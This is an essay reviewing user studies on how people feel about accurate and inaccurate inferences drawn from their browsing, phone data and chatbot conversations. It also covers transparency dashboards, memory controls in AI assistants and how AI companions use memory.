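In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), Jeffrey Warshaw and his colleagues showed people profiles of their personality and values that a program had derived from their own social media posts. Participants found the profiles "creepily accurate" and disliked sharing them in many situations, but often shared them anyway because refusing carried social risks. Good Times, a Santa Cruz newspaper, reported that the study had 18 volunteers. A qualitative study of that size can't show whether the accuracy made the profiles creepy.

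The study also casts some doubt on accuracy ratings in general. Participants felt unqualified to change much in their profiles because they trusted the "expert" algorithm, so some may have called a profile accurate just because a program had produced it.

Two later studies of advertising profiles, which Reitinger and colleagues summarize, suggested the opposite. Wei and colleagues (2020) showed people what Twitter had inferred about them for advertisers. People were more likely to be comfortable with accurate inferences, consider them fair and want more of them. Dolin and colleagues (2018) found similar results with Google's advertising interests.

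Reitinger and colleagues' own study appeared to overturn these findings. Their browser extension guessed people's interests from the pages they visited and copied what Google's ad settings listed about them. The 73 people with the full version could see ten charts on things such as Google's guesses about their age and income, when they seemed to go to bed, and which of their interests might be sensitive. The other participants saw simpler charts. After at least a week, everyone rated how creepy each chart was and whether it accurately reflected them as a person.

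The paper concludes that people found accurate charts creepier, but its results are mixed. For five of the 18 charts across all versions, people who thought a chart described them well also tended to find it creepier, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.57. The paper lists a correlation of zero for the other 13. But in a regression that combined the ratings, people found charts slightly less creepy when they considered them accurate about themselves (an odds ratio of 0.8, where below 1 means less creepy).

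These results may be compatible, because the regression held concern about privacy constant. If accurate charts are creepier because they raise that concern, controlling for it would hide the effect. Still, "accuracy makes some charts creepier" is a fairer summary than "accuracy makes tracking creepier". Reitinger and colleagues also asked people directly, and 61% agreed that accuracy was related to creepiness, but that doesn't show whether they thought accuracy increased or decreased it.

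Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested inferences from much more intimate material. They paid 465 Americans $15 each to install an app and give it access to their contacts, calendar, location and at least ten photos. Language models searched this data for sensitive facts, and the app showed each person five inferences chosen for being sensitive, specific and probably accurate. For one person, the app inferred ADHD and a prescription for Concerta, partly from a calendar entry that read "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". For another, it inferred membership of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in the area belonged to it.

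Participants were generally more comfortable with accurate inferences, even from an app that looked for their secrets. They rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. They were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Across all inferences, accuracy and comfort had a weak but clearly positive correlation of 0.263. The correlation was also positive for every topic with at least ten inferences, though for sexual orientation it was only 0.11 and not statistically significant.

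### Uncomfortable when wrong and when right

Monteiro and colleagues found that both accurate and inaccurate inferences could make people uncomfortable. Their program read up to 100 of each participant's recent ChatGPT conversations and produced about 410 inferences per person on average. Each of the 18 participants chose six that stood out, and the program added six it scored as especially sensitive. One person had too few inferences in one category, so the participants rated 215 in total. They could see which messages had led to each inference.

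Fifteen inferences were accurate but made the participant uncomfortable. One concerned legal records related to gender identity, which the participant called a sensitive subject in the current political climate. Another 22 inferences were inaccurate and also made the participant uncomfortable. In one, the program treated a detail from a job description pasted into a chat as a fact about the applicant. In another, it treated a single request as a lasting habit.

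The two groups are similar in size, but participants rated far more inferences as accurate than as inaccurate. If "inaccurate" means a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5, there were 34 inaccurate inferences and 166 accurate ones. About 65% of the inaccurate inferences made people uncomfortable, compared with 9% of the accurate ones. Monteiro and colleagues' results therefore match Radway and colleagues' finding that a wrong inference is much more likely to bother someone than a right one.

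But accurate inferences can still account for many of the bad reactions because they are so common. Radway's 465 participants each saw five inferences, and about 1,130 of the total were accurate and 410 extremely inaccurate. If people were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences, they were neutral or uncomfortable about roughly 390 of them, compared with about 300 of the extremely inaccurate ones. A better model would make fewer mistakes, so it would probably cause less discomfort overall, but a larger share of the remaining discomfort would come from correct inferences.

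Participants also gave different reasons for disliking the two kinds of inference. When an accurate inference made them uncomfortable, 65.3% of their explanations described the information as sensitive or private, and only 15.5% mentioned its accuracy. One person worried that an inference revealing a connection to addiction recovery might expose other people in recovery. When participants were comfortable with an accurate inference, 33.6% of their explanations mentioned its accuracy and 40.7% mentioned that it wasn't sensitive.

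Some people worried about what others might do if they believed the app's errors. One participant, whose income the app had overestimated, didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake. But another person whose income was overestimated was happy for people to believe it, and a third didn't mind if the app overstated the prestige of their job. These two knew the inference was wrong and accepted it anyway, so their comfort depended on how it made them look.

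### Accurate, but not worth knowing

The woman who asked for help with a sick-leave note might not mind an inference about her and still think the assistant had no reason to make it. To find such cases, Monteiro and colleagues asked participants whether each inference was accurate and whether it would be valuable for the system to know. Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences (14%) were of little value for the system to know. Monteiro and colleagues call these oversteps.

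In the interviews, the most common reason participants gave for objecting to an inference was that it concerned a part of their life for which they didn't use ChatGPT. Twelve of the 18 gave this reason, including one who used it mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Nine couldn't see what use the information would be to the system. One of them accepted an inference about how she planned things but wondered why the system "would want to know that". Only five objected because the information was sensitive.

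Many oversteps thus involved ordinary facts that seemed out of place. If the assistant concluded from the sick-leave note that the woman always finishes her work before she rests, the conclusion would not be shameful and might even flatter her. She could still think that a program she uses to edit text had no business forming a view of her character.

The 23 oversteps may include inferences that were useless but not objectionable, though. Only 15 accurate inferences made participants uncomfortable, so at least eight of the 23 oversteps did not. The interviews are better evidence that people thought the system should not have known something, and 17 of the 18 participants described at least one such case.

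Monteiro and colleagues also asked participants whether each inference felt like a violation of personal boundaries and whether they had expected the system to make it. Participants were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising.

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
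| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |

The 23 inferences in the top row are not the same group as the 23 oversteps. The remaining 98 inferences fell outside these three groups.

People were less comfortable with inferences they found intrusive, but this is hardly informative because "this violates my boundaries" and "I am comfortable with this" are nearly opposites. Surprise also reduced comfort, even in a statistical model that accounted for intrusiveness. Among intrusive inferences, those people had expected were rated an average of 1.43 points higher for comfort than those that caught them off guard. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to reach it from what she had written.

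Many people probably underestimate what companies can infer. Warshaw and Woodruff (2016), in *Intuitions, analytics, and killing ants*, interviewed 21 Americans with a high school education and found that few believed companies could make the deeply personal inferences that were already routine. To someone who believes this, a wrong inference is reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that companies don't know much about her. She learns from a correct one that she has been underestimating them, and perhaps that she revealed more than she meant to over years of conversations.

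### The same inference in other hands

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference. Average comfort was 3.75 for the assistant's company using it to improve future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using it to choose ads, and 2.34 for outside tools using it when acting on the user's behalf. Comfort was more than a point lower when the inference went outside the assistant's company, even though its accuracy was the same.

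One participant said that help with emails was worth some intrusion on personal boundaries, and that using the assistant meant accepting that intrusion. Nobody had agreed to this with advertisers, and some participants feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as poor health or trouble managing time. People wanted to approve each action an outside tool took. But about half of the participants reasoned about advertisers and outside tools in the same way, because tools that act for people were too abstract for them. Ratings of outside tools may change as such tools become familiar.

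The questions also paired each recipient with a different purpose. People may have objected to advertisers having the inference at all, or only to its use in advertising. To find out, researchers would have to vary the purpose while keeping the recipient and the inference the same, for example by asking about the assistant's own company using it to sell ads.

Reitinger and colleagues saw a similar shift when they mentioned data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Of the people who saw Google's guesses about their demographics, 57% found it creepy that this information was associated with them, but 82% found it creepy that data brokers could sell it.

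Monteiro and colleagues then tested which of a person's ratings predicted comfort with each use. Once their model included usefulness, intrusiveness, surprise and how meaningful the inference was, accuracy did not significantly predict comfort for any of the three recipients. Usefulness strongly predicted comfort with the assistant's company using an inference, but was essentially unrelated to comfort with advertisers using it.

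Whether accuracy makes people more comfortable may depend on how much they gain from it. Participants usually thought that accurate inferences were also valuable for the system to know, with a correlation of 0.65. The woman with the sick-leave note might therefore welcome an accurate picture of her health if it led to better answers. She would gain much less from an advertiser having the same picture, so its accuracy would give her little reason to feel comfortable. This explanation is a hypothesis for larger studies to test, since the study had only 18 participants, who were mostly young and very familiar with AI.

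### What could reconcile the results

| | Reitinger and colleagues | Radway and colleagues | Monteiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 browser users | 465 phone users | 18 ChatGPT users |
| Source of the inferences | Web browsing and Google's ad settings | Contacts, calendar, location and photos | Recent conversations |
| Likely recipient in people's minds | Trackers and data brokers | A university research app | The assistant, then advertisers and outside tools |
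| Main question | Is it creepy? | Are you comfortable with it? | Are you comfortable with it? |
| Reaction to greater accuracy | Creepier for 5 of 18 charts | More comfortable | Less often uncomfortable |

Part of the conflict probably comes from the studies asking different questions. "Creepy" and "uncomfortable" overlap, but a person could find it creepy that an app had worked out her religion and still be comfortable with the app knowing it. She might also find a wrong guess funny rather than creepy, but be uncomfortable with it staying on file. On accuracy, Radway's participants judged single statements, such as whether they had ADHD, while Reitinger's judged whether an entire chart reflected them as a person. An accurate chart captures much more about someone than a single true statement does.

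The recipients of the data differed at least as much. Participants in the browser study were told how trackers follow people around the web, whereas those in the phone study had just chosen to hand over their data and were repeatedly assured that university researchers would protect it and then delete it. Given how much the recipient mattered to Monteiro's participants, this difference alone could explain why accuracy seemed threatening in one study and harmless in the other.

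Reitinger and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their extension used people's current browsing, while the Google and Twitter profiles in earlier studies may have been out of date. That could explain the difference from those studies, but not why Radway and colleagues found the opposite with an app that also used current data.

The role of sensitivity is less clear. Sixty-six percent of people found the chart of possibly sensitive interests creepy, the highest share for any chart. But people whose browsing suggested more sensitive interests did not find that chart significantly creepier than people with fewer did. Reitinger and colleagues conclude that more sensitive data isn't necessarily creepier. However, they classified interests as sensitive using other people's ratings from Dolin's study, and people may differ in how sensitive they find an interest such as weight loss. Only 73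 people saw the chart, so they could also have missed a modest effect.

Radway's participants decided for themselves what was sensitive, which avoids the first problem but creates another. A participant who has just said that an inference makes her uncomfortable has to give a reason, and "it's private" may do little more than restate her discomfort. So the 65.3% figure shows how people explain their discomfort, but is weaker evidence of what caused it.

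The accuracy ratings may also be biased. People may call an inference wrong because they dislike it, which would make accurate inferences look more comfortable than they are. Some people enjoyed flattering mistakes, so not everyone does this, but nobody knows how common it is. Easygoing participants might also rate everything generously. Radway and colleagues' correlation pools all the inferences without separating these participants from the others, but Monteiro and colleagues' models do allow for differences between participants.

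### How the four accounts do

Contextual integrity predicts that people's comfort with an inference depends on who receives it and for what purpose, whether or not it is accurate. The ratings for different recipients fit this well, and so does the most common reason for calling an inference an overstep. In Reitinger and colleagues' regression, the strongest predictor of finding a chart creepy was also finding it creepy for data brokers to sell the chart's information, with an odds ratio of 9.0. The ratio is that high partly because both questions used the word "creepy".

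Contextual integrity doesn't explain why wrong inferences bother people so much more often than right ones when the same information goes to the same recipient. Nissenbaum could reasonably reply that being wrong about someone is a separate offence. The father in the Target story first complained about an error, and a theory of privacy doesn't have to explain that complaint.

The ambiguity account predicts that people will be less comfortable with surprising inferences than with expected ones, and Monteiro and colleagues found that they were. Some of Radway's participants said they were comfortable with an accurate inference because it was obvious or already available elsewhere. But Monteiro's participants could look up the messages behind each inference, so lack of an explanation can't be the whole reason that surprising ones bothered them. Inferences that were intrusive but not surprising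 also had an average comfort rating of 3.17, well below the 4.82 for those that were neither.

A simple version of the control account predicts that accurate inferences will feel worse than false ones, because they give others more power over a person. Radway and colleagues' main result contradicts this. The account fits the findings better if people mainly want a say in how others see them, which is closer to what Marmor and Susser argue. False inferences and unwanted true ones both reduce that say, so both should cause discomfort. This version also explains why some people welcomed mistakes that made them look richer or more successful, which the other accounts don't predict. It also fits the low ratings for tools that can act on an inference, since those tools would use knowledge about a person to make decisions on her behalf.

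The sceptics expect people to disagree about what is creepy and to react to things unrelated to harm. The first prediction holds, since no more than two thirds of participants agreed about even the most provocative chart. But the reactions of Monteiro's participants seem to follow harm more closely than the sceptics expect. The participants were mostly relaxed about the inferences, but became wary of the recipients who might exploit those inferences or make mistakes with them. Their fears about advertisers and outside tools may be exaggerated, but they concern real possibilities.

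### Separating accuracy from sensitivity

None of these studies controlled which inferences were true, so accurate and inaccurate inferences may have differed in other ways. Radway's app could hardly be wrong about a counselling appointment that someone had entered in a calendar, but it often misjudged people's incomes from where they lived. Vague statements are also easier to get right than specific ones and usually reveal less, so people may be comfortable with some accurate statements because they are vague.

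An experiment could separate these factors. Researchers would first ask participants about their health, money, habits and tastes in a long questionnaire, and have them rate how private they considered each topic. Some weeks later, the same people would see statements that a system had supposedly inferred from their chats. The researchers would randomly vary whether each statement was true and whether it concerned a private or an ordinary topic.

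For example, a woman who has asthma and considers her health private might read that she has asthma or, falsely, that she has migraines. On an ordinary topic, she might read that she prefers tea, which is true, or coffee, which is false. True and false statements would have to be equally specific and flattering. She would rate her comfort before anyone asked about accuracy, so the question didn't draw her attention to it. Researchers could also tell half of the participants that only the assistant would use the inferences and the other half that advertisers would see them.

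The false statements would deceive participants, so the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards and avoid frightening claims, such as that a participant has a serious disease. They would also have to check that participants didn't trace the true statements back to the questionnaire, since that would remove much of the surprise.

If people preferred true statements about ordinary topics but false ones about private topics, accuracy would help in the first case and hurt in the second. Both large studies could then be right about the inferences they showed. If people preferred true statements about both, being right would not in itself make things worse, and Reitinger and colleagues' result would need another explanation, such as that people were thinking of data brokers. But people might still be much less comfortable with true statements about private topics than about ordinary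 ones. In that case, a more accurate assistant would less often upset the woman by wrongly saying she has migraines, but she would still mind that it knew about her asthma.

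## Do explanation and control repair it?

If a woman minds that an assistant has correctly inferred her asthma, a more accurate model won't help. Its developer could explain the inference to her or give her control over it. The ambiguity account predicts that the explanation will help, and the control account predicts that the control will. Contextual integrity predicts that neither will make up for information having gone where it shouldn't, although asking her beforehand might have made the flow acceptable.

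### Telling people beforehand

*Unraveling the personalization paradox* (Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues, 2015) examines whether people respond better to a personalized ad when the company collected their data openly. Open collection means telling people at the time, as The Economist's website did with a box about cookies at the top of each page. When collection is covert, people find out only later, often from the ad itself. Advertisers defended covert collection as less disruptive, and one industry body estimated that constant requests for consent would make online tasks take 2.5 times as long.

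An exploratory Facebook field study and data from a personalized advertising campaign, both reported by Aguirre and colleagues, suggested that clicks dropped sharply when people realized a company had collected their information without their consent. The researchers then ran three experiments to test the explanation. People said they were more likely to click on a more personalized ad than a less personalized one only when the company collected their data openly. When it collected the data covertly, the extra personalization made people feel vulnerable, a state the researchers associate with powerlessness and a loss of control.

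All three accounts can explain this result. Advance notice tells people where the information will come from, but it also gives them a chance to leave, and Aguirre and colleagues treat staying as a form of consent. Explanations shown with the ad separate these effects better, because by then people can no longer refuse to have their data collected. In Kim, Barasz and John's experiments, such explanations reduced interest when they disclosed that information had been tracked across websites or inferred. So openness may have helped in Aguirre and colleagues' experiments because it came early enough for people to act on it.

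Companies could also offset the damage from covert collection by placing the ad on a website people trusted, or by adding an icon explaining how the advertiser collected and used their data. The icon at least informs people. Placing the ad on a trusted website gives them no information about the advertiser's data and no control over it, so it can make them more willing to click without changing anything they might object to.

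### More privacy control, but the same advertising

Tucker (2014), in *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, used an unexpected change at Facebook to measure whether control affects how people respond to personalization. Facebook gave its users more control over their personal information while a nonprofit that supported women's education in East Africa was testing ads with randomly varied text on the site. Some ads used information that people had posted about themselves, such as a celebrity they liked, and others were generic.

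After the change, people were nearly twice as likely to click on the personalized ads. In a 2011 draft, which describes five weeks of data from before and after the change, Tucker reported that the likelihood more than doubled. The generic ads showed no comparable improvement, so people hadn't simply become keener on the charity or on Facebook advertising. But Facebook changed the settings for everyone at once, so Tucker had no comparison group with the old settings. Something else at about the same time, such as news coverage of the new settings, could have made people less wary of personalized ads in particular.

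The result fits the control account well, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret it as a reduction in reactance. It is harder to explain with contextual integrity. Facebook did not change how advertisers used data to target people, and the nonprofit used the same information in the same way as before, yet its ads became much more effective. Nissenbaum could reply that clicks don't measure whether a flow of information is appropriate. People who felt safer on Facebook may have stopped worrying about the ads without learning anything about them.

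That reply seems right about clicks, but it also reveals a problem with control as a remedy. A company can give people a real choice about one thing and benefit when they become more tolerant of another. If an assistant let the woman with the sick-leave note choose who could see her chats, she might mind its career advice less, even though her choice had no effect on that advice.

### Seeing the profile can make people less comfortable

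Other researchers have shown people what a system inferred about them and checked whether their attitudes changed. In the browser study, Reitinger and colleagues questioned participants before and after they used the extension for a week. Among the 73 people with the most revealing charts, the share uncomfortable with trackers inferring their interests rose from 50% to more than 65%. The share who intended to use private browsing rose from 26% to 39%.

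At the end of the week, almost half of the people who used the plainest version of the extension, which showed a short summary, were comfortable with such inferences, compared with less than a quarter of those who had the full charts. Seeing more information was thus associated with less comfort, though Reitinger and colleagues describe the effects as small and had chosen the charts to provoke a reaction. The new intentions may also have been weak. Only 14% of the people with the full charts clicked a button for advice on protecting their privacy, a smaller share than in either of the other groups.

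In the phone study, Radway and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their photos, calendar, location and contacts. They asked at the start and again after participants saw what language models inferred from their own data. Comfort fell for all four. For a typical participant, the researchers' model implies that the odds of a higher comfort rating fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for the calendar, 52% for location and 40% for contacts.

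Radway and colleagues conclude that comfort fell most when the inferences were accurate and made people uncomfortable. Their statistics clearly support the claim about discomfort. For photos, the odds fell by about 83% among people one standard deviation less comfortable than average with their inferences, but by only 39% among those one standard deviation more comfortable. The evidence about accuracy is much weaker. Comfort fell slightly more among people with more accurate inferences for each kind of data, but the difference was statistically clear only for contacts. The margins of error in the contacts analysis are dozens of times smaller than in the other three, which may indicate a calculation error.

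The study also had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question twice in about half an hour may guess what the researchers hope to find. But 52% said in their own words that they would change how they granted permissions, and many gave specific reasons. Some now had a better understanding of what their photos and calendars contained, and others had a better understanding of what an app could infer from them. Thirteen people instead said they would be more comfortable sharing data.

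These explanations did not give people the reassurance that the ambiguity account would lead a developer to hope for, but they may have helped people make a better decision. Someone who learns that her calendar reveals her medication has a good reason to stop sharing it. A company that judges its explanations by how calm users feel afterwards will tend to drop the ones that reveal something users would want to act on. This may partly explain why, as Reitinger and colleagues note, people often react well to companies' transparency tools but are generally uncomfortable with what researchers' tools show them.

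Discomfort isn't inevitable, though. After seeing inferences from their own ChatGPT histories, participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues gave an average rating of 4.33 out of 5 for feeling interested and 1.67 for feeling upset. They were rating their reactions to an assistant they had chosen, not to trackers or social media apps. Even so, one woman was shaken by an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and intensive coursework. It brought back the struggle and made her realize how much she had told OpenAI.

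### A dashboard for a model's guesses

The inferences in these studies came from programs that researchers had built or, in part of the browser study, from Google's ad settings. A chat model also makes inferences about its user during ordinary conversation, without recording them anywhere. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a prototype that displayed some of these inferences beside the chat and let people change them. It ran on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, now several generations old.

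A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, 5,120 of them in this model. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether these lists contained information about the user's age, gender, education and wealth. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the imaginary user had a known characteristic, such as being male or over 64. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the model's numbers at that point.

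They then trained a probe for each category, which is a simple formula for reading the numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers, θ is the list of weights, and σ converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations that weren't used to train them. With real people, they were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation.

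A probe could pick up information that has no effect on the model's answers, so Chen and colleagues also tried changing that information. They trained another set of probes to find the direction in which the model's internal numbers differ between, say, richer and poorer users, and shifted the numbers that way in ten layers while the model wrote its reply. When they asked how to get to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's wealth to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

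Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Eight were surprised that the model made guesses about them or that the guesses were so accurate. Five said seeing the guesses was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. But participants strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00). One woman said that if the model was always guessing, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". These responses support both the ambiguity and the control accounts, although volunteers with this background are probably unusually curious about how a chatbot works.

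Participants liked the controls most when the model was wrong about them. It assumed one man was a woman and kept suggesting dresses, which he could fix with a click. But participants also used the controls to find out how the model treated other people. When one participant set his wealth to low, the model shortened a ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Three found that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

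The same woman who preferred to see the guesses got better answers after she told the model she was male. She said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". She could see the model's guess about her gender and change it, so she had both an explanation and a working control. She objected that the model gave women worse answers and that she could avoid them only by misdescribing herself. The dashboard helped her discover this unequal treatment, which someone without it would not have noticed, but it could not correct the problem.

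### Values drawn from casual conversation

People can immediately check a guess about their age or gender, but they may be less sure about their own values, which gives an explanation more power to persuade them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat over several weeks with "Day", a chatbot instructed to behave like a good friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. In a later interview, the researchers showed each participant a language model's conclusions from the chats.

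One display mapped the topics each person had discussed and linked them to the original messages. For another, the model predicted the participant's answers to a 57-item values questionnaire and gave reasons for each. Its predictions were within one point of the participant's own answers, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. Two random answers would be that close about 44% of the time. When participants compared unlabelled charts of the two sets of results, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the model's.

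Several participants called the map of their conversations impressive, and 70% said they did not feel uneasy seeing their conversations analysed, but 85% were concerned about companies making such profiles. This resembles the gap Monteiro and colleagues found between the assistant's own company and advertisers, and suggests that explaining the analysis clearly to users doesn't settle who else may have the information. The display also changed how some people saw the earlier chats. One said that Day had seemed like a person, but "in the background ... Day was taking notes". She called it sneaky even though she had written the messages herself and could see how the model used them.

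Explanations could also lead people to drop correct objections. One man had rated his country's security and stability five out of six in importance to him. The model gave him two because the subject had never come up. After reading this he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but not mentioning national security to a chatbot is very weak evidence of not caring about it. Another participant found it easier to resist the model's explanation when it cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't value wealth.

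Yun and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that make people stop and think, by giving reasons for and against an inference, showing how uncertain it is, and linking to the messages it was based on. These explanations should help people catch mistakes. They would do less for someone who agrees with an inference but doesn't want a company to have it.

### Correcting a wrong inference and restricting a right one

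Monteiro and colleagues found that their participants wanted to handle unwelcome inferences in two ways, correction and restriction. Correction means changing or withdrawing a wrong inference. When the program treated one participant's single request as a lasting habit, she wanted to reply, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Restriction means leaving an inference in place but limiting who can use it and for what.

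A correction button is of little use to someone who objects to an accurate inference. If the woman with the sick-leave note really has a chronic illness, she has nothing to correct, and she could only use the button to enter something false, much as the TalkTuner user did when she posed as a man. Even when the inference is wrong, correcting it can mean giving up some privacy, because she may have to explain why she was off work twice that winter.

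Current assistants offer some of each, and several of their controls do neither job completely.

| Control | If the inference is wrong | If it is right but unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a saved topic (Claude) | Corrects it | Can take out a detail, but for every purpose |
| Deleting a stored memory (common across assistants) | Removes it | Removes it for every purpose |
| "Don't mention this again" (ChatGPT) | Does not correct the source | Reduces mentions but leaves the source in place |
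| Separate memory for each project (Claude) | Does not correct it | Keeps it apart from other projects |
| Leaving sensitive subjects out unless the user opts in (Claude) | Keeps errors about them out of memory | Keeps them out of memory |
| Turning memory off | Stops its use in later chats | Stops its use in later chats, along with everything helpful |

None of these controls lets the woman tell the assistant to consider her illness when planning travel but not when giving career advice. Separate projects come closest, provided she sorts her conversations in advance and never mentions her health in the wrong one. She could also type the rule into a chat, but she would depend on the assistant to remember it and apply it correctly.

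Monteiro and colleagues argue that the usual single opt-out doesn't fit people's concerns well. They propose letting users accept or reject an inference when the system makes it, and later correct it, restrict it or let it expire. Users would also approve each outside recipient and purpose separately. Participants relied on seeing the messages behind an inference to decide which of these controls they wanted. Some inferences, for example, were based on messages from someone else who shared the account.

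Monteiro and colleagues note that reviewing inferences prompt by prompt takes effort, and that approving every action an outside tool takes could become too burdensome. Defaults could reduce this work. Participants were less comfortable with the assistant's company using inferences about their relationships (3.11 out of 5) than about their interests (4.17), so a developer might restrict the use of relationship inferences unless the user says otherwise. But people's comfort varied so much within each category that the researchers warn against banning whole categories.

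All of these controls apply to what an assistant stores or passes on, but TalkTuner's guesses arose within a single conversation. Turning memory off would keep the woman's illness out of next month's chat about a promotion, but the model could still guess her age, education or income from how she writes in that chat and give her different advice based on those guesses.

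## Is the trouble in knowing or in saying?

The woman with the sick-leave note could tell ChatGPT not to mention her illness again, or she could delete the memory of it. The first option is enough if she just dislikes being reminded. But if she dislikes a company having the record, that option may be worse than doing nothing, because she would stop seeing any sign that the record exists.

### Names, profiles and a dossier

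In April 2025 some users noticed ChatGPT calling them by names they had never told it. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) reported that some found this creepy. According to Economy Middle East, Simon Willison called it "creepy and unnecessary", and others found it invasive and artificial.

This looks like a complaint about saying. A first name is hardly a secret, and few people would mind that OpenAI had it, presumably from their account. But the greeting also showed users that the assistant could see something they hadn't known it could see, and some may have been reacting to that. Knowing and saying are hard to separate in most complaints of this kind, because people usually learn what an assistant knows when it mentions it.

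A month later Willison objected to the feature that let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. The title of his post, *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), suggests that he minded the dossier itself, but his complaint about the picture of his dog was that an old conversation had put an unwanted sign in it. That complaint would have disappeared if ChatGPT had kept the dossier but drawn what he asked for, though he might still have disliked the dossier.

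Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, on the team's first memory feature. The team meant to let users see and edit their profiles, but people were "ridiculously sensitive" about them. A user told that he "has narcissistic tendencies" would reply "No I do not!", so the team hid the profiles. Hiding a profile stops complaints whether people minded the description itself or only minded reading it, so the lack of complaints afterward doesn't show which they minded.

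### What users of AI companions want

People who use AI companions often talk to the same character for months, so they have a lot of experience with being remembered. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 of these users and asked eight of them in detail about times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or raised it unprompted.

Some users liked hearing about the past. One praised a companion for asking whether the jasmine she had prepared last time had dried yet, because the question continued something they had been doing together. Another described a role-play character who again put the user's hand in his pocket, without mentioning that he had done so before. Both companions used a memory without announcing that they remembered.

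Other memories were accurate but badly timed. One companion asked "are you okay?" while its user was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days earlier. Another reminded a user who wanted an iced drink not to have anything cold. Saying nothing would have fixed the karaoke case. But the user who wanted the iced drink objected that an old preference had overridden a present choice, and that would still have been true if the companion had suggested tea without mentioning the memory.

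Several people also wanted control over the memories themselves. One asked the companion to check before using any of them, and others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it kept. In *Biased or Personalized?*, one software developer said that ChatGPT "doesn't need to remember personal information too", then said that it should feel like a machine, not a human. The first remark sounds like an objection to the knowledge, but an assistant that remembered everything and never showed it might have felt enough like a machine to this developer.

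Guo and colleagues conclude that permissions to keep, use and mention a fact are separate. They wrote instructions that make a model check whether each memory is still true, whether the user has allowed this use of it, whether it would improve the answer, whether now is the right time, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. They warn that a user who forbids a topic has not given the companion permission to use it covertly. Asking can also be unwelcome, because the question itself can be the unwanted reminder.

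The instructions were tested on five models with 80 invented scenarios. In one, a user who had slept badly before an exam wanted to celebrate finishing it. A model with only brief instructions suggested setting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing for the evening, which brought both up. With the full instructions, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk. Two language models compared the answers and preferred the full instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, though the results for the GPT and Claude models were inconclusive. No human rated the answers, and there is now good evidence that language models judge the use of memory differently from the people the memories are about.

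### 87 people judge answers built on their own memories

That evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study in which people compared answers to their own questions. Participants first ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts that produced a profile of them and a list of their recent queries. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month.

For each query, the researchers' software picked out nine memories. One of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) then wrote two answers, one with the memories and one without. Participants saw the answers side by side and chose the one they would rather receive. After removing careless or incomplete responses, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people.

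The researchers also varied the model's instructions for using the memories. Under the conservative instructions, the model could use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. Under the ordinary ones, it was supposed to work in relevant memories naturally. Under the aggressive ones, it was supposed to look for connections to the user's life in every query and refer to relevant memories explicitly.

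| Instructions | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same | Preferred the answer without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43.3% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary | 38.7% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| Aggressive | 34.6% | 16.2% | 49.3% |

The gaps in the first two rows are small enough to be chance, but people clearly preferred no memory when the model was instructed to use it aggressively. The model received memories under all three sets of instructions, so the decline is hard to attribute to how much it knew. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning memories, because the aggressive instructions made the model both use more memories and talk about them more.

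The model that wrote the answers mattered at least as much. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude's answers with memory to those without by 48.1% to 36.5%. Under the same instructions, they preferred Gemini's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. So a memory can help or hurt depending on how the model uses it in the answer.

One of the comparisons shows how hard individual choices are to interpret. A participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the model had to ask what "them" meant. With memory, which included a plan to watch a Spider-Man trilogy, it recommended one film a night, and the participant slightly preferred this answer.

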